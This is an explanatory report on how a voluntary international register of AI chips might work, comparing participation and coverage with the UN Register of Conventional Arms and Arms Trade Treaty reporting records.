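# Voluntary international registers of AI compute: participation, coverage and what they miss

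## What a compute register would record and how to measure its success

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Compute is the processing capacity that these chips supply. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips and about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

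Training a leading AI model can take thousands of these chips at once. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can count them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for overseeing AI through its hardware mainly for these reasons, and describes an international register of AI chips as one option.

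A compute register would list reported transfers or holdings of AI chips, and an international body or a group of states would keep it. A transfer here means a change in a chip's owner or country that the register's rules require participants to report. Most proposals would back the register with law. A voluntary one would depend on states and companies choosing to report, as states do when they send the United Nations their yearly figures on arms imports and exports. Nobody appears to have run a compute register yet, so how many would report, and how much of the world's compute their reports would cover, can only be inferred from older schemes for weapons, nuclear material and chemicals, from the first reporting rules for data centers, and from known cases of chip smuggling.

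### From designer to data center

Nvidia designs chips and sends each design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For AI chips, the foundry is mostly TSMC in Taiwan. The foundry prints the circuits on silicon wafers in a plant, or fab. The foundry or a packaging company then cuts up the wafer, joins each processor to its memory and tests the result. Server makers mount the finished chips in machines, often eight to a machine, and sell the machines to data center operators directly or through resellers.

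Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible American chip register in 2024, noted that most chip designers other than Nvidia and AMD keep their chips and sell cloud access to them. These chips may move to another country without changing owner, so a register's definition of a transfer needs to cover changes of country as well as changes of owner.

Every company along the route could report something, and each has a blind spot.

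| Who reports | What the report could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Wafers or chips made for each designer | The final buyer and country |
| Packaging company | Finished, working chips | The final buyer and country |
| Designer | Sales by model and first buyer | Where server makers and resellers send the chips |
| Server maker or reseller | Buyer and delivery address | Any later resale |
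| Data center operator | Chips installed, their location and capacity | Chips that never arrived |

A foundry could give nearly exact production figures but has little idea where the chips end up. Data center operators know where their chips are, but there are far more of them to persuade. Most researchers favor the foundry end because it has few producers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the number of facilities for advanced chips (those below 14 nanometers) at fewer than two dozen as of 2023, and argues that a register is easier to enforce for a product with so few producers than for a commodity with many.

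*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also favors tracking chips over searching for data centers, because a secret data center may be hard to find and new distributed training methods let many smaller sites work together as one. It proposes locating the chips at some starting point, through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring fabs, and then keeping them under observation. The starting point matters for any register, because one that logs only new transfers omits the chips already installed when it opens.

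A fab could in theory leave some of the chips it makes unreported. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips" and think they are unlikely, partly because a secret fab near the state of the art would be enormously difficult to build. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) still includes random on-site inspections of fabs, to check that no production line is making unregistered chips.

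### The main proposals

The proposals differ most in who would file the reports. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) draws on nuclear inspections to imagine a binding treaty under which states would notify an international organization of the cutting-edge AI chips on their territory. They would report each chip's location, technical specifications and unique identifier, and keep the entries up to date. They would also declare the machines that make the chips. Baker uses the scheme to show that inspectors could verify chip accounts mainly with methods that have already worked for nuclear arms control, and says it is not a policy suggestion.

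Sastry and colleagues suggest that policymakers could require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report each transfer. Auditors could then use the ledger to detect diversion (the movement of goods to a user or use other than the one declared or authorized) and to assign liability for it. Fabs, packaging companies and cloud providers would help keep the chain of custody intact. A physical identifier on each chip would make this easier, though the paper describes adding one cheaply and safely as an unsolved problem. It also warns that such tracking could infringe on privacy and that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse the records. The coauthors disagree about which of the paper's options would be desirable at all.

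Belfield's version starts from the same company reports and builds toward a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. In the first phase, the United States and its allies set up chip identifiers and a registry that follows each chip from fabrication to destruction. Random audits and a formal chain of custody come next, followed by security features on the chips. In the last phase, states that stay outside the companion safeguards system may not import advanced chips in large numbers. Belfield thinks that reports from only six companies, none of them Chinese, would be enough to begin: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

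*Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), proposes a Global Compute Registry under a new international consortium, which the G7 would help to found and any country could join. Owners of large chip clusters in member states would have to report each cluster's location and capacity, and any change of possession. They would also check users' identities and report who they let use the cluster and for what. This would cover remote access (the use of chips in someone else's data center over a network), which a list of transfers would miss. CFG does not set out any inspections. The registry would publish a yearly estimate of the world's compute.

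*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering chips at the manufacturing stage, using production volumes, specifications and sales records from chip makers, fabs and suppliers. Inspectors would check the entries against fab logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large cloud companies.

Baker calculates how many chips inspectors would need to check. They would draw identifiers at random from the declared list and ask the operator to produce those chips. If a fraction *f* of the chips is in violation, a random sample of *n* chips contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. Baker assumes 2.5 billion relevant chips, a deliberately high figure, and a violation that needs 100,000 of them. Then *f* is 0.00004, and about 58,000 checks a year give a 90 percent chance of detection. A violation with 10,000 chips would take about 580,000 checks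 for the same chance of detection. Both numbers are a very small share of the total. But sampling covers only declared chips, so Baker adds other measures for undeclared ones, including instruments on the production machines, scrutiny of what fabs buy, and inspections of suspect sites.

### What remains if reporting is voluntary

None of these proposals is for a purely voluntary register. Baker proposes a treaty obligation. Sastry and colleagues and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* discuss requirements on companies. CFG's plan lets countries choose whether to join, but owners in member states must report. The following is therefore inference about what would remain of these proposals if reporting were voluntary.

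Under voluntary participation, Baker's scheme would be reduced to national declarations that inspectors could not check. States would probably report totals but withhold locations and identifiers because they are sensitive, and sampling depends on those details. The ledger proposed by Sastry and colleagues would still record transfers by companies that cooperate, but it could hardly assign liability for a missing chip, because a reseller who sells to a smuggler can decline to take part. CFG's registry might still include location and capacity, since many operators already advertise both. Information on customers and their uses would likely be the first to be left out.

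If participation were voluntary, Belfield's plan would lose its incentive, the threat of being cut off from chips, and most of its later phases. The first phase is more likely to succeed than anything else discussed here, because a handful of large companies can agree to report without waiting for a hundred governments, and they already keep the sales records.

A register could even operate without state involvement. A non-profit body could hold the list, chip makers could enter each new chip, and buyer and seller could both confirm every sale. Without the buyer's confirmation, a seller could report chips as sold while still holding them. To give later owners a reason to keep their entries current, the maker could pay a deposit of, say, 5 percent of the price, which the body would return to the registered owner in five yearly installments. For a $40,000 chip, each installment would be $400,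 which would cover some paperwork but hardly deter a smuggler.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no international compute register and no publicly known negotiation for one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April, rates chip registries as feasible in the near term and only the analysis of trade data as "currently deployable".

The closest existing measures are American and national. On November 19 the US Commerce Department put into force a rule that, among other things, requires licenses for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), deliveries to qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt from the license requirement if the exporter, re-exporter or transferor reports them. This is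 a kind of transfer report, but it goes to one government and covers one class of exempt shipments.

A second measure, the Chip Security Act, is close to becoming law. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, and congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The version that a House committee passed in March also required chip makers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. That requirement would produce a list of suspected diversions rather than a record of where all the chips went. Nvidia has announced that it will require specialized AI cloud companies outside the United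 States to run software that can locate their processors for US government audits.

Extending such measures into a worldwide record would be a large step even for the United States. Convergence Analysis found clear American precedents for making American organizations report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for making two foreign organizations report a sale between themselves. It expected substantial resistance from allies if the United States tried to require this. Avellar and Grunewald are more hopeful about verification. Their paper, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), examines methods that American authorities could introduce within about a year to verify where chips are, who uses them and for what. It suggests that the same methods could help to monitor a future international agreement.

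### Participation and coverage

A register's success can be measured by participation or coverage, which are easy to confuse. Participation is the share of eligible states or companies that submit a report for a given year. Coverage is the share of the real volume that appears in the reports. Suppose that 90 of 100 eligible states report, but the other 10 ship 80 percent of the world's AI chips. Participation is then 90 percent, but the exporters' reports cover at most 20 percent of the trade. Belfield's six companies would produce the reverse pattern, because they are a tiny share of the firms that handle AI chips but account for a large share of the chips.

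A nil return is a report stating that there was nothing to report that year. Nil returns widen the gap between participation and coverage, since a state that reports importing no AI chips raises participation but adds nothing to coverage. The report still has some value, because without it nobody could tell whether the state had imported no chips or had failed to report.

Coverage is the product of three shares:

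coverage = *s* × *h* × *c*

Here *s* is the share of the real volume that the rules define as reportable, *h* is the share of that reportable volume that participants handle, and *c* is the share of their own reportable volume that participants enter in the register. Multiplying invented values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 gives coverage of 0.504, or about half. Of the missing half, 20 percentage points fall outside the rules, 24 come from non-participants, and 5.6 are omissions by participants. Complete reporting by participants would raise coverage only to 56 percent, whereas coverage would reach 72 percent if every non-participant joined and reported as completely as current participants do.

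Those who draft the rules set *s*, sometimes without noticing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out that an agreement has to specify which chip types it tracks, and the paper leaves aside consumer graphics processors and ordinary central processors. Exempting small owners, which Sastry and colleagues raise as a possible answer to the privacy problem, also lowers *s*, as does setting a minimum size for reportable clusters.

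"Volume" also needs a unit. A plain count of chips gives old and new models equal weight, so a better measure is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing performance. The total also depends on which events are counted. One chip may pass from designer to server maker to reseller to data center, and a register that adds up all three sales counts it three times. A register could also capture 90 percent of first sales but have current locations for far fewer chips if later resales go unreported. For anyone worried about diversion, the share of chips with known current locations is the relevant measure.

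Calculating a register's coverage requires an estimate of total compute from outside the register's own reports, such as from producers' published sales or customs statistics. Any error in that estimate carries over into the coverage figure.

### Mirror reports

A mirror report is the other party's report of the same transfer, whether that party is the exporter or the importer. Readers can compare the two parties' figures, and an import entry can reveal a shipment that the exporter did not report.

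Suppose exporters report a share *p* of the reportable volume and importers, independently, a share *q*. Both sides then stay silent on (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and at least one report exists for

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.2 (again, invented values), this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, only 8 percentage points more than the exporters' reports cover alone. Both sides report just 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 of the volume, so their figures can be checked against each other for only about an eighth of the trade.

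In the earlier example, the exporters' *p* would be *h* × *c*, or 0.63. If importers independently reported a fifth of the reportable volume, total coverage would rise from 50 to 56 percent. Their reports would not cover the 20 percent outside the rules, which neither side has to report.

Assuming that exporters and importers report independently probably overstates coverage, because the openness of a trade tends to affect both parties. Two allied governments with nothing to hide may both report a sale, while a smuggler's supplier and customer will both keep quiet. Suppose half of a market's volume is open and half is secretive. Exporters report all of the open half and 20 percent of the secretive half, an average of 0.6. Importers report 40 percent of the open half and none of the secretive half, an average of 0.2. These averages are the same as before, but only 0.60 of the volume is now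 reported at least once, because importers report only sales that exporters also report. The same problem arises when a company ships its own chips to its own data center abroad, because one head office writes both reports.

Without any assumption about independence, the true figure lies between the larger of *p* and *q* and their sum, capped at 1. For 0.6 and 0.2, the range is 0.60 to 0.80. The upper end would require importers to report only shipments that exporters leave out. This might happen where a large exporter refuses to take part and its customers are willing to report, but for diverted chips the lower end is the safer guess.

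When the exporter and importer both report a shipment, their reports may disagree for innocent reasons. The exporter may record a December shipment in one year and the importer may record its arrival in the next. One may count servers and the other chips, or the shipment may pass through a third country, so that each side names a different partner. Serial numbers would resolve most of these cases, but they would make the reports far more revealing, and a voluntary register can't require them.

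## The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The closest existing model for a voluntary compute register is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a public list of the major weapons that states sell to each other. The UN General Assembly founded it in December 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. *The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) describes most arms deals before that date as hidden from public view. The founders hoped that yearly declarations by sellers and buyers would reveal a dangerous build-up of weapons early and reduce suspicion between rivals. The register is not based on a treaty, and it has no inspectors and no penalty for states that fail to report.

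### What states report

The current rules are in UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the yearly letter in which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) asks member states for their figures. UNROCA is the register's acronym. Governments have until May 31 to report the major weapons that they exported and imported in the previous calendar year. There are seven categories:

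- battle tanks
- armored combat vehicles
- large-caliber artillery
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters, including armed drones with rotors
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

Since 2003 states have also been able to report small arms and light weapons, from revolvers to portable anti-aircraft missiles. This eighth category has a lower status than the others, because the UN asks for this data only from states "in a position to do so".

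An entry lists the other country and the number of items. States may leave out the weapon's model, and an entry without it can be nearly useless. Russia reported that it delivered 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021 without naming the model, whereas Belarus reported four MiG-29s to Serbia. According to Holtom and colleagues, China and Russia have given only numbers for 30 years. A compute register with the same rule could show a delivery of 1,000 AI chips but not whether they were the latest model or one several generations older.

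As background, states may also report the weapons their forces already hold and those they bought from their own industry. The Register still mainly covers exports and imports. Since the UN asks both exporter and importer to report, each transfer should appear twice.

A state that traded no major weapons can send a nil return. If it expects no such trade for three years, it can send one "rolling" nil return for the whole period. UNODA publishes the reports in an online database, and a group of government experts reviews the categories about every three years.

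### How many states report

In the early 2000s more than 120 states a year, about two-thirds of the UN's members, reported to the register. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, counted only 40 reports, from 21 percent of UN members, on 2021 transfers by the end of August 2022. The institute warned that this would be the lowest level in the register's history if no more reports came.

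The table compares the early counts with a count from August 2026, by which time more reports had arrived. The early figures for most years up to 2022 are from *International transparency in arms procurement and military expenditure as confidence-building measures* (Wezeman and Wezeman), a chapter in several yearbooks of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The figure for 2021 is from UNIDIR, and those for 2023 and 2024 are from UNODA, which counts reports by the year they arrived. The August 2026 figures are from *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), a presentation by an official of the Arms Trade Treaty's secretariat. Nijs gives separate numbers for reports in the register's database and for others on UNODA's website, and the table adds the two.

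| Year of the transfers | Earlier count of reports | Count in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 61 (end of 2020) | – |
| 2018 | 43 (end of 2020) | – |
| 2019 | 39 (end of 2020) | – |
| 2020 | 39 (end of 2021) | – |
| 2021 | 40 (August 2022) | 65 |
| 2022 | 70 (end of 2023) | 79 |
| 2023 | 71 (during 2024) | 72 |
| 2024 | 75 (during 2025) | 76 |
| 2025 | – | 72 |

The 72 reports for 2025 came from 37 percent of UN members. Participation has recovered from its low point to a little over half of its peak, and the 2025 figure may still rise.

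Participation rates depend heavily on when the reports are counted. The UN's July 2022 summary listed only 37 reports for 2021, but the total reached 56 by the end of 2022 and has since risen to 65, so part of the apparent collapse in participation was late reporting. For the 2024 cycle, UNODA's disarmament yearbook gives 65 reports and its February 2026 letter gives 71, presumably because more arrived in between. Late reporting would probably do more harm in a compute register, because a two-year-old list of AI chips omits much of the world's newest capacity, whereas a warship reported two years late is still in service.

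UNODA also notes that 175 states, about nine in ten, have reported to the Register at least once, but some of them have not reported for decades.

### Why states stopped reporting

Most of the missing reports would have been nil returns. Holtom and colleagues put nil returns at an average of 59 percent of submissions in 2000–2003 and at 10 percent for 2020. With 120 reports a year in the first period, that is about 71 nil returns and 49 reports with transfers. The 39 reports for 2020 included about 4 nil returns and 35 reports with transfers. Nil returns therefore account for roughly 67 of the 81 lost reports, and the number of states declaring transfers fell by only about 14.

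The decline has therefore reduced coverage less than participation, although the register no longer shows which of the states that don't report have bought nothing. A compute register would probably face the same problem on a larger scale, since most countries import few advanced AI chips and would gain little from reporting that every year.

Weak administration partly explains why some governments don't report. The experts who reviewed the register in 2022 found that many governments had no dedicated staff to collect the data, that some had several other reports to write, and that UNODA had little capacity to chase missing reports. The United States failed to report in 2022 because of staffing problems, according to Wezeman and Wezeman, and sent its report a year later. Some governments also saw no connection between a list of tanks and warships and their own worries, such as terrorism and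 organized crime.

The number of reports rose from 56 in 2022 to 70 in 2023 after UNODA made a special effort to encourage participation, which seems to have helped. Ten of the additional states were in the Americas.

Workload cannot be the whole explanation. The Arms Trade Treaty legally requires its parties to report, using almost the same form as the register. Wezeman and Wezeman found that 52 states published their treaty reports for 2020, but only 34 of them also reported to the register. The other 18, including Italy, had already collected and published the figures and only needed to send a copy. Secrecy and staff shortages do not explain this very well. The most likely reason is that nobody in the ministry thought reporting to the register mattered.

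The Arms Trade Treaty's report form now has a box that lets the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs reuse the data for the register. States ticked it on 41 of the 70 treaty reports for 2025, according to Nijs. This fix takes little effort, and a compute register could copy it by accepting reports that companies or governments already file elsewhere.

The effect of politics on reporting is harder to measure because states rarely explain why they do not report. After a General Assembly request in 2016, UNODA sent governments a questionnaire asking for their reasons. Only 17 replied, too few for the next expert group to learn much. China and the United States both failed to report in 2021, and neither gave a public reason. Russia did not report its transfers for 2022, the year of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Holtom and colleagues feared that Ukraine's suppliers would also become more secretive,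 since details of deliveries could reveal Ukrainian capabilities, but the other nine of the ten largest exporters all reported for that year.

Some states seem less willing to report when the information will be public. In 2023, 51 of the 57 states in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) gave each other confidential data on their forces and major weapons, but only 36 submitted the public report on arms transfers. The confidential exchange is also older and rests on a firmer commitment, so secrecy probably explains only part of the difference.

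### What share of the trade the reports cover

The arms trade is concentrated enough that a few dozen reports could cover nearly all of it. SIPRI (2026) identified 66 states that exported major weapons in 2021–25. The 25 largest accounted for 98 percent of the volume and the top five for 70 percent. SIPRI measures volume in its own unit, which weights weapons by military value instead of price, much as an H100-equivalent weights chips by performance.

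UNIDIR found that the 20 largest exporters of 2012–21, which SIPRI estimates accounted for 98 percent of transfers, had all published export data through the register or the Arms Trade Treaty. This figure is far more encouraging than 21 percent participation, but it doesn't measure yearly coverage. A state counts toward the 98 percent if it has ever published export data under either scheme, even if it skipped years or omitted many deliveries. Exporters' reports to the register would cover 98 percent of the trade only in a year when all 20 reported to it and left nothing out.

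Actual coverage has fallen well short of this. At the end of 2021, the United States had not reported its transfers for 2020. It accounted for 36 percent of world exports in 2016–20, so even perfect reports from every other exporter would have covered only about 64 percent, and China had not reported either. Participation has been strong among the 20 largest exporters since 1992, half of which have reported for at least 27 of the register's first 30 years, but the absence of one large exporter can still remove a third of the volume.

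Participants also leave some transfers out of their reports. The American report for 2022 listed exports of 44 combat aircraft to seven countries. Wezeman and Wezeman found at least 17 more in other public sources: 12 for Qatar, 4 for South Korea and 1 for India. The report therefore covered at most 72 percent of that year's American combat aircraft exports by number. The missing deliveries were already public, so the cause was probably careless record-keeping or a difference in definitions, not an attempt to hide them.

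UNODA estimates that the register captures around 90 percent of the global arms trade by volume. It gives no date or calculation for this and cites only the fairly consistent reporting of the largest exporters. The estimate may be about right for years when reporting is good, but it is too high for any year when the United States doesn't report.

The UN Report on Military Expenditures is a related voluntary scheme in which governments report their yearly military spending. It shows how low coverage can be when the largest states consistently stay out. Forty-three states reported for 2019 and the same number for 2020, a participation rate of 22 percent, which was close to that of the arms register at the time. The reporting states accounted for 29 percent of world spending in 2019, by SIPRI's figures, and 25 percent in 2020. The two largest spenders, the United States and China, did not report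 for either year.

Yet their spending was public. SIPRI tried to estimate the 2020 budgets of 168 states and found that 152 had published them in official sources. Low coverage in an international register therefore doesn't always mean that the information is unavailable. Governments may just have seen no reason to send the UN a number that anyone can look up. Whether this would hold for AI chips depends on how much companies and governments publish on their own.

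### How well the two sides' reports match

Importers' reports have added little to the register, although double reporting should catch omissions. In their review of the reports for 2019, Wezeman and Wezeman compared exporters' and importers' figures for armored combat vehicles. Exporters reported sending 445 vehicles to 11 states that also took part in the register. Importers reported receiving only 100 from participating exporters, less than a quarter as many.

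Governments interpret the weapon categories differently and disagree about what counts as a transfer and when it takes place, so the gap does not prove that anyone lied.

Sometimes neither the exporter nor the importer reports a transfer. For 2019, these unreported transfers included an estimated 12 combat aircraft and 12 attack helicopters from Russia to Egypt, and 2 combat aircraft from China to Myanmar. For 2020, Russia left out an estimated 19 combat aircraft for Algeria, Egypt and Syria, and none of the three recipients took part in the register. Secrecy may explain these cases, as it would with diverted chips. But Germany's transfer of an estimated 24 armored vehicles to Austria also went unreported for 2019, and neither government had an obvious reason to hide it.

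The register has nonetheless revealed some transfers. In its report for 2020, Belarus disclosed that it had exported 40 tanks to Uganda, a transfer that had probably not been public before. The best-known case began with a Ukrainian report that listed tanks, artillery and small arms for Kenya. In 2008, shortly after Ukraine submitted the report, pirates seized a ship carrying more Ukrainian weapons to Kenya. Journalists and arms specialists then established that at least some of the shipments to Kenya had gone on to what is now South Sudan.

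Holtom and colleagues credit the public entry with making an open debate about Kenya's role possible. But the entry listed Kenya, the declared destination, and it took an act of piracy and an outside investigation to find the real one. A compute register that recorded only the first country of delivery would have the same weakness, although its entries would at least give investigators a starting point.

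### The states that stay out

Europe dominates reporting to the register. The table groups the 70 reports submitted in 2023, which cover 2022 transfers, by region and compares them with each region's share of world arms imports.

| Region | Reports for 2022 | Share of world imports, 2021–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 37 | 33% |
| Americas | 15 | 5.6% |
| Asia and Oceania | 9 | 31% |
| Africa | 7 | 4.3% |
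| Middle East | 2 | 26% |

States in Asia, Oceania and the Middle East together sent 11 reports but received 57 percent of the weapons. The number of reports is a crude guide to coverage, since one from India, the second-largest importer, matters more than dozens from small states. India reported for 2019 and 2020, but several other large buyers persistently fail to report. As of the end of 2023, Saudi Arabia had never reported, Egypt had reported once, for 1992, and Qatar three times. Pakistan had reported 22 times but not since its report for 2015. Algeria and the United Arab Emirates also did not report for 2019 or 2020.

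Most of these states have armed rivals nearby. A register meant to warn of dangerous build-ups would need to include their purchases in particular, but these states presumably have the most to lose from reporting them.

The large exporters have a better record, with some gaps. South Korea did not miss a report until the one for 2019. Through 2022, Russia had missed only two, for 2011 and 2022. China reported every year in the decade before 2021, then missed the report for 2020, due in 2021, and reported again for 2022.

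China's longest absence began in the late 1990s, when it stopped reporting because the United States was listing American arms deliveries to Taiwan. Exporters are asked to name the UN member state that received the weapons, and Taiwan is not a UN member. In China's view, these entries treated a Chinese province as a country. Most accounts date China's return to 2007, after the United States had stopped making the entries.

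The outcome raised participation but reduced coverage. China, a large exporter, resumed reporting, while American deliveries to Taiwan disappeared from the register. Taiwan could not report them itself because only UN members report. A UN compute register would face this problem from the start, since most AI chips come from Taiwan. It would have to find a neutral way to enter them, perhaps by naming the factory or company instead of the state, or risk losing either China's participation or the entries.

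### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Trump directed the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, including the register. *Trump Pulls U.S. Out of the UN Register of Conventional Arms*, an article on the firearms news site AmmoLand, makes the gun-rights case for the decision. It concedes that American reports never involved private gun owners and that the register created no legal obligations. But it objects that the data fed into studies of small arms, which campaigners could use, along with the UN's definitions, to build pressure for gun control in the United States. The White House said more broadly that the bodies on its list operate contrary to American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty.

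A voluntary register has no membership to give up, so a state can only stop reporting, and it can resume in any later year. It is unclear whether the United States sent a report for 2025. The episode shows that a voluntary, non-binding scheme can still face domestic opposition, even from people its rules do not affect.

The United States accounted for 42 percent of world arms exports in 2021–25, so without its reports, other exporters' reports could cover at most 58 percent. If Russia also submitted no report, as it did not for 2022, the maximum would fall to about 51 percent. These figures are five-year averages, and the American share in any single year may be higher or lower.

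Importers could restore some of the loss by reporting what they buy from the United States. Suppose that they report a share *q* of it and that all other exporters report everything. Coverage is then

0.58 + 0.42 × *q*.

If importers reported half of their American weapons, coverage would be 79 percent. The 2019 figures for armored vehicles suggest that half is too high. Importers reported only 100 vehicles, or 22 percent of the 445 that exporters reported. At that rate, coverage would be about 67 percent. This is a rough guess from one category in one year, and it is generous because the comparison included only importers that took part in the register, which many do not.

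Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Pakistan together took 17.4 percent of world arms imports in 2021–25. Any of those arms that came from the United States would now have no entry in the Register from either the exporter or the importer. Qatar received at least 12 American combat aircraft in 2022, and these were missing even before the withdrawal because the American report omitted them and Qatar did not report.

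### Weapons that never cross a border

All of these percentages refer to international transfers. A tank that a country builds for its own army is not a transfer, so it falls outside the register's core and the country need not report it. Only four states included purchases from their own industry in their reports for 2021, as did four of the 70 that reported for 2022. Only 12 of those 70 reports included data on existing stocks.

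The omission makes the register misleading about any country that replaces imports with its own production. China's arms imports fell by 72 percent between 2016–20 and 2021–25 as it expanded its capacity to design and build weapons, but its military spending rose by 7.4 percent in 2025, to an estimated $336 billion. A reader who saw only the register's import entries might conclude that China was arming more slowly.

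Licensed production opens a second gap. Many buyers now negotiate the right to build or assemble a foreign weapon at home, using the seller's technology. The finished weapon then never travels from one country to the other, and UNIDIR notes that states do not report it as an international transfer, even though the buyer's army gains the same equipment as it would from an import. Mirror reports and perfect participation would not close this gap, because it reduces *s*, the share of the volume that the rules make reportable.

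The rules are also unfair to importers, who have to disclose most of their new weapons, while a country with a large arms industry can disclose almost nothing. Expert groups have considered this imbalance at every review since 1994. The 2019 group held that countries that make their own weapons should be as transparent as those that buy abroad. But until 2022, the only change any group recommended was a standard form for states that chose to provide the data.

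The wording has since become a little stronger. In its 2025 call for reports, UNODA still quoted a resolution that invited states to give home production and holdings as "background information". Resolution 80/28, which the General Assembly adopted on December 1, 2025, instead "calls upon" states in a position to do so to provide these data in addition to their exports and imports. Reporting them remains voluntary. Holtom and colleagues favored giving home production the same status as imports because the register would then show more accurately how countries arm themselves. They did not expect such a change to bring in many more states.

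## The Arms Trade Treaty: what a legal duty to report adds

An obvious remedy for low participation in a voluntary register is to make reporting compulsory. The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) did this for the same kinds of weapons, using almost the same form, so its record gives a rough idea of how much a legal duty adds. The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. Members sent their first reports, on 2015 transfers, in 2016.

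### What the treaty requires

Article 13(3) requires each member to report its conventional arms exports and imports for the previous calendar year by May 31. The treaty's secretariat passes the reports on to the other members. Reports must cover small arms, which are optional in the UN register, and a member that traded nothing must still file a report saying so. The treaty sets no penalty for failing to report.

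A member can meet this duty by reporting the transfers it authorized instead of those that took place, and authorizations can be well above deliveries. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) found that, of the 22 states whose public reports for 2024 listed exports of major weapons, twelve reported deliveries, four reported authorizations, and six mixed the two or did not say which they meant. A compute register that allowed the same choice could show a license for 10,000 AI chips when only 2,000 shipped.

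Members may also leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. Fifteen of the 50 states with public reports for 2024 said they had done so. Poland's report omitted its donations to Ukraine and listed no imports of major weapons. SIPRI's *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) ranks Poland as the world's seventh-largest arms importer in 2021–25 and puts Ukraine's share of Polish exports at 94 percent. Some of those exports were presumably sales rather than donations, but the report probably missed much of Poland's trade, and every participation rate still counts it as a full report.

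Finally, a member can restrict its whole report to the secretariat and the other members.

### How many members report

By late August 2025, 72 of the 113 members due to report on 2024 had done so, or 64 percent, according to Nijs. The campaign coalition Control Arms (2026) told the treaty's conference in August 2026 that the ATT Monitor, a research project that assesses the reports every year, had found 68 percent using a later cut-off. By then, 69 percent had reported on 2024. For 2025, 70 of 115 members had reported, or 61 percent, compared with the 37 percent of UN members that reported to the voluntary register.

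Late reports keep raising these rates for years, as they do for the register. For 2021, 57 percent of the members due to report had done so by the August 2022 conference. The rate had risen to 62 percent by a working group meeting a few months later and to 72 percent by March 2026, according to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting's *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026). The table gives the secretariat's figures for selected years.

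| Year of the transfers | Members due to report | Rate at the first conference after the deadline | Rate in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 61 | 72% | 87% |
| 2017 | 89 | 54% | 75% |
| 2020 | 105 | 54% | 75% |
| 2021 | 110 | 57% | 73% |
| 2022 | 110 | 58% | 73% |
| 2023 | 112 | 57% | 72% |
| 2024 | 113 | 64% | 69% |
| 2025 | 115 | 61% | 61% |

States have had up to a decade to catch up on reports for the earliest years but only a few months for the latest, which makes the last column look like a long decline. At the same early stage, the rate fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first two years and has since stayed between 54 and 64 percent. The 2024 rate has risen 5 points in a year and the 2023 rate 15 points in two, so the 2025 rate will probably end up around 70 percent. Only 41 percent of the reports due for 2025 arrived on time.

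### Why newer members report less

Part of the remaining decline comes from growth in membership. The secretariat calculated in March 2026 that the 61 states that already owed a report in the first year had a reporting rate of 83 percent for 2024, compared with 68 percent for all members. The original group's rate has fallen only slightly from 87 percent for 2015. About 51 of those 61 states reported for 2024, so the other 52 members sent about 26 of the 77 reports, a rate of 50 percent.

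The secretariat's explanation for missing reports is that many newer members have no established system for controlling arms transfers. A government that keeps no records of transfers cannot report them, even if it is legally required to. Paraguay, which does report, told the working group that it still struggles to reconcile customs data with other agencies' figures. A binding compute register would probably meet the same problem in countries that have never tracked imports of AI chips.

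As of October 2025, 23 members had never reported. Inexperience does not explain every gap, because five of them (Guinea and four Caribbean island states) had owed reports since the first year. Seventeen of the 23 were small island states or least developed countries. Two of the 23, the Central African Republic and Togo, sent their first reports in 2026.

None of these 23 states is among the 25 largest arms exporters, so their absence hardly affects coverage of exports. France leaves a far larger gap, because it accounted for 9.8 percent of world arms exports in 2021–25 and had not submitted its report for 2024 by October 2025, four months after the deadline.

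### Reports that only members can read

The share of reports that were restricted rose from 8 percent for 2015 to 35 percent for 2020. It has since settled at about 30 percent, and the secretariat put it at 31 percent for 2024. According to Stohl and Bramlett, 10 of the 22 states that had restricted their 2024 reports by October 2025 had never made a report public.

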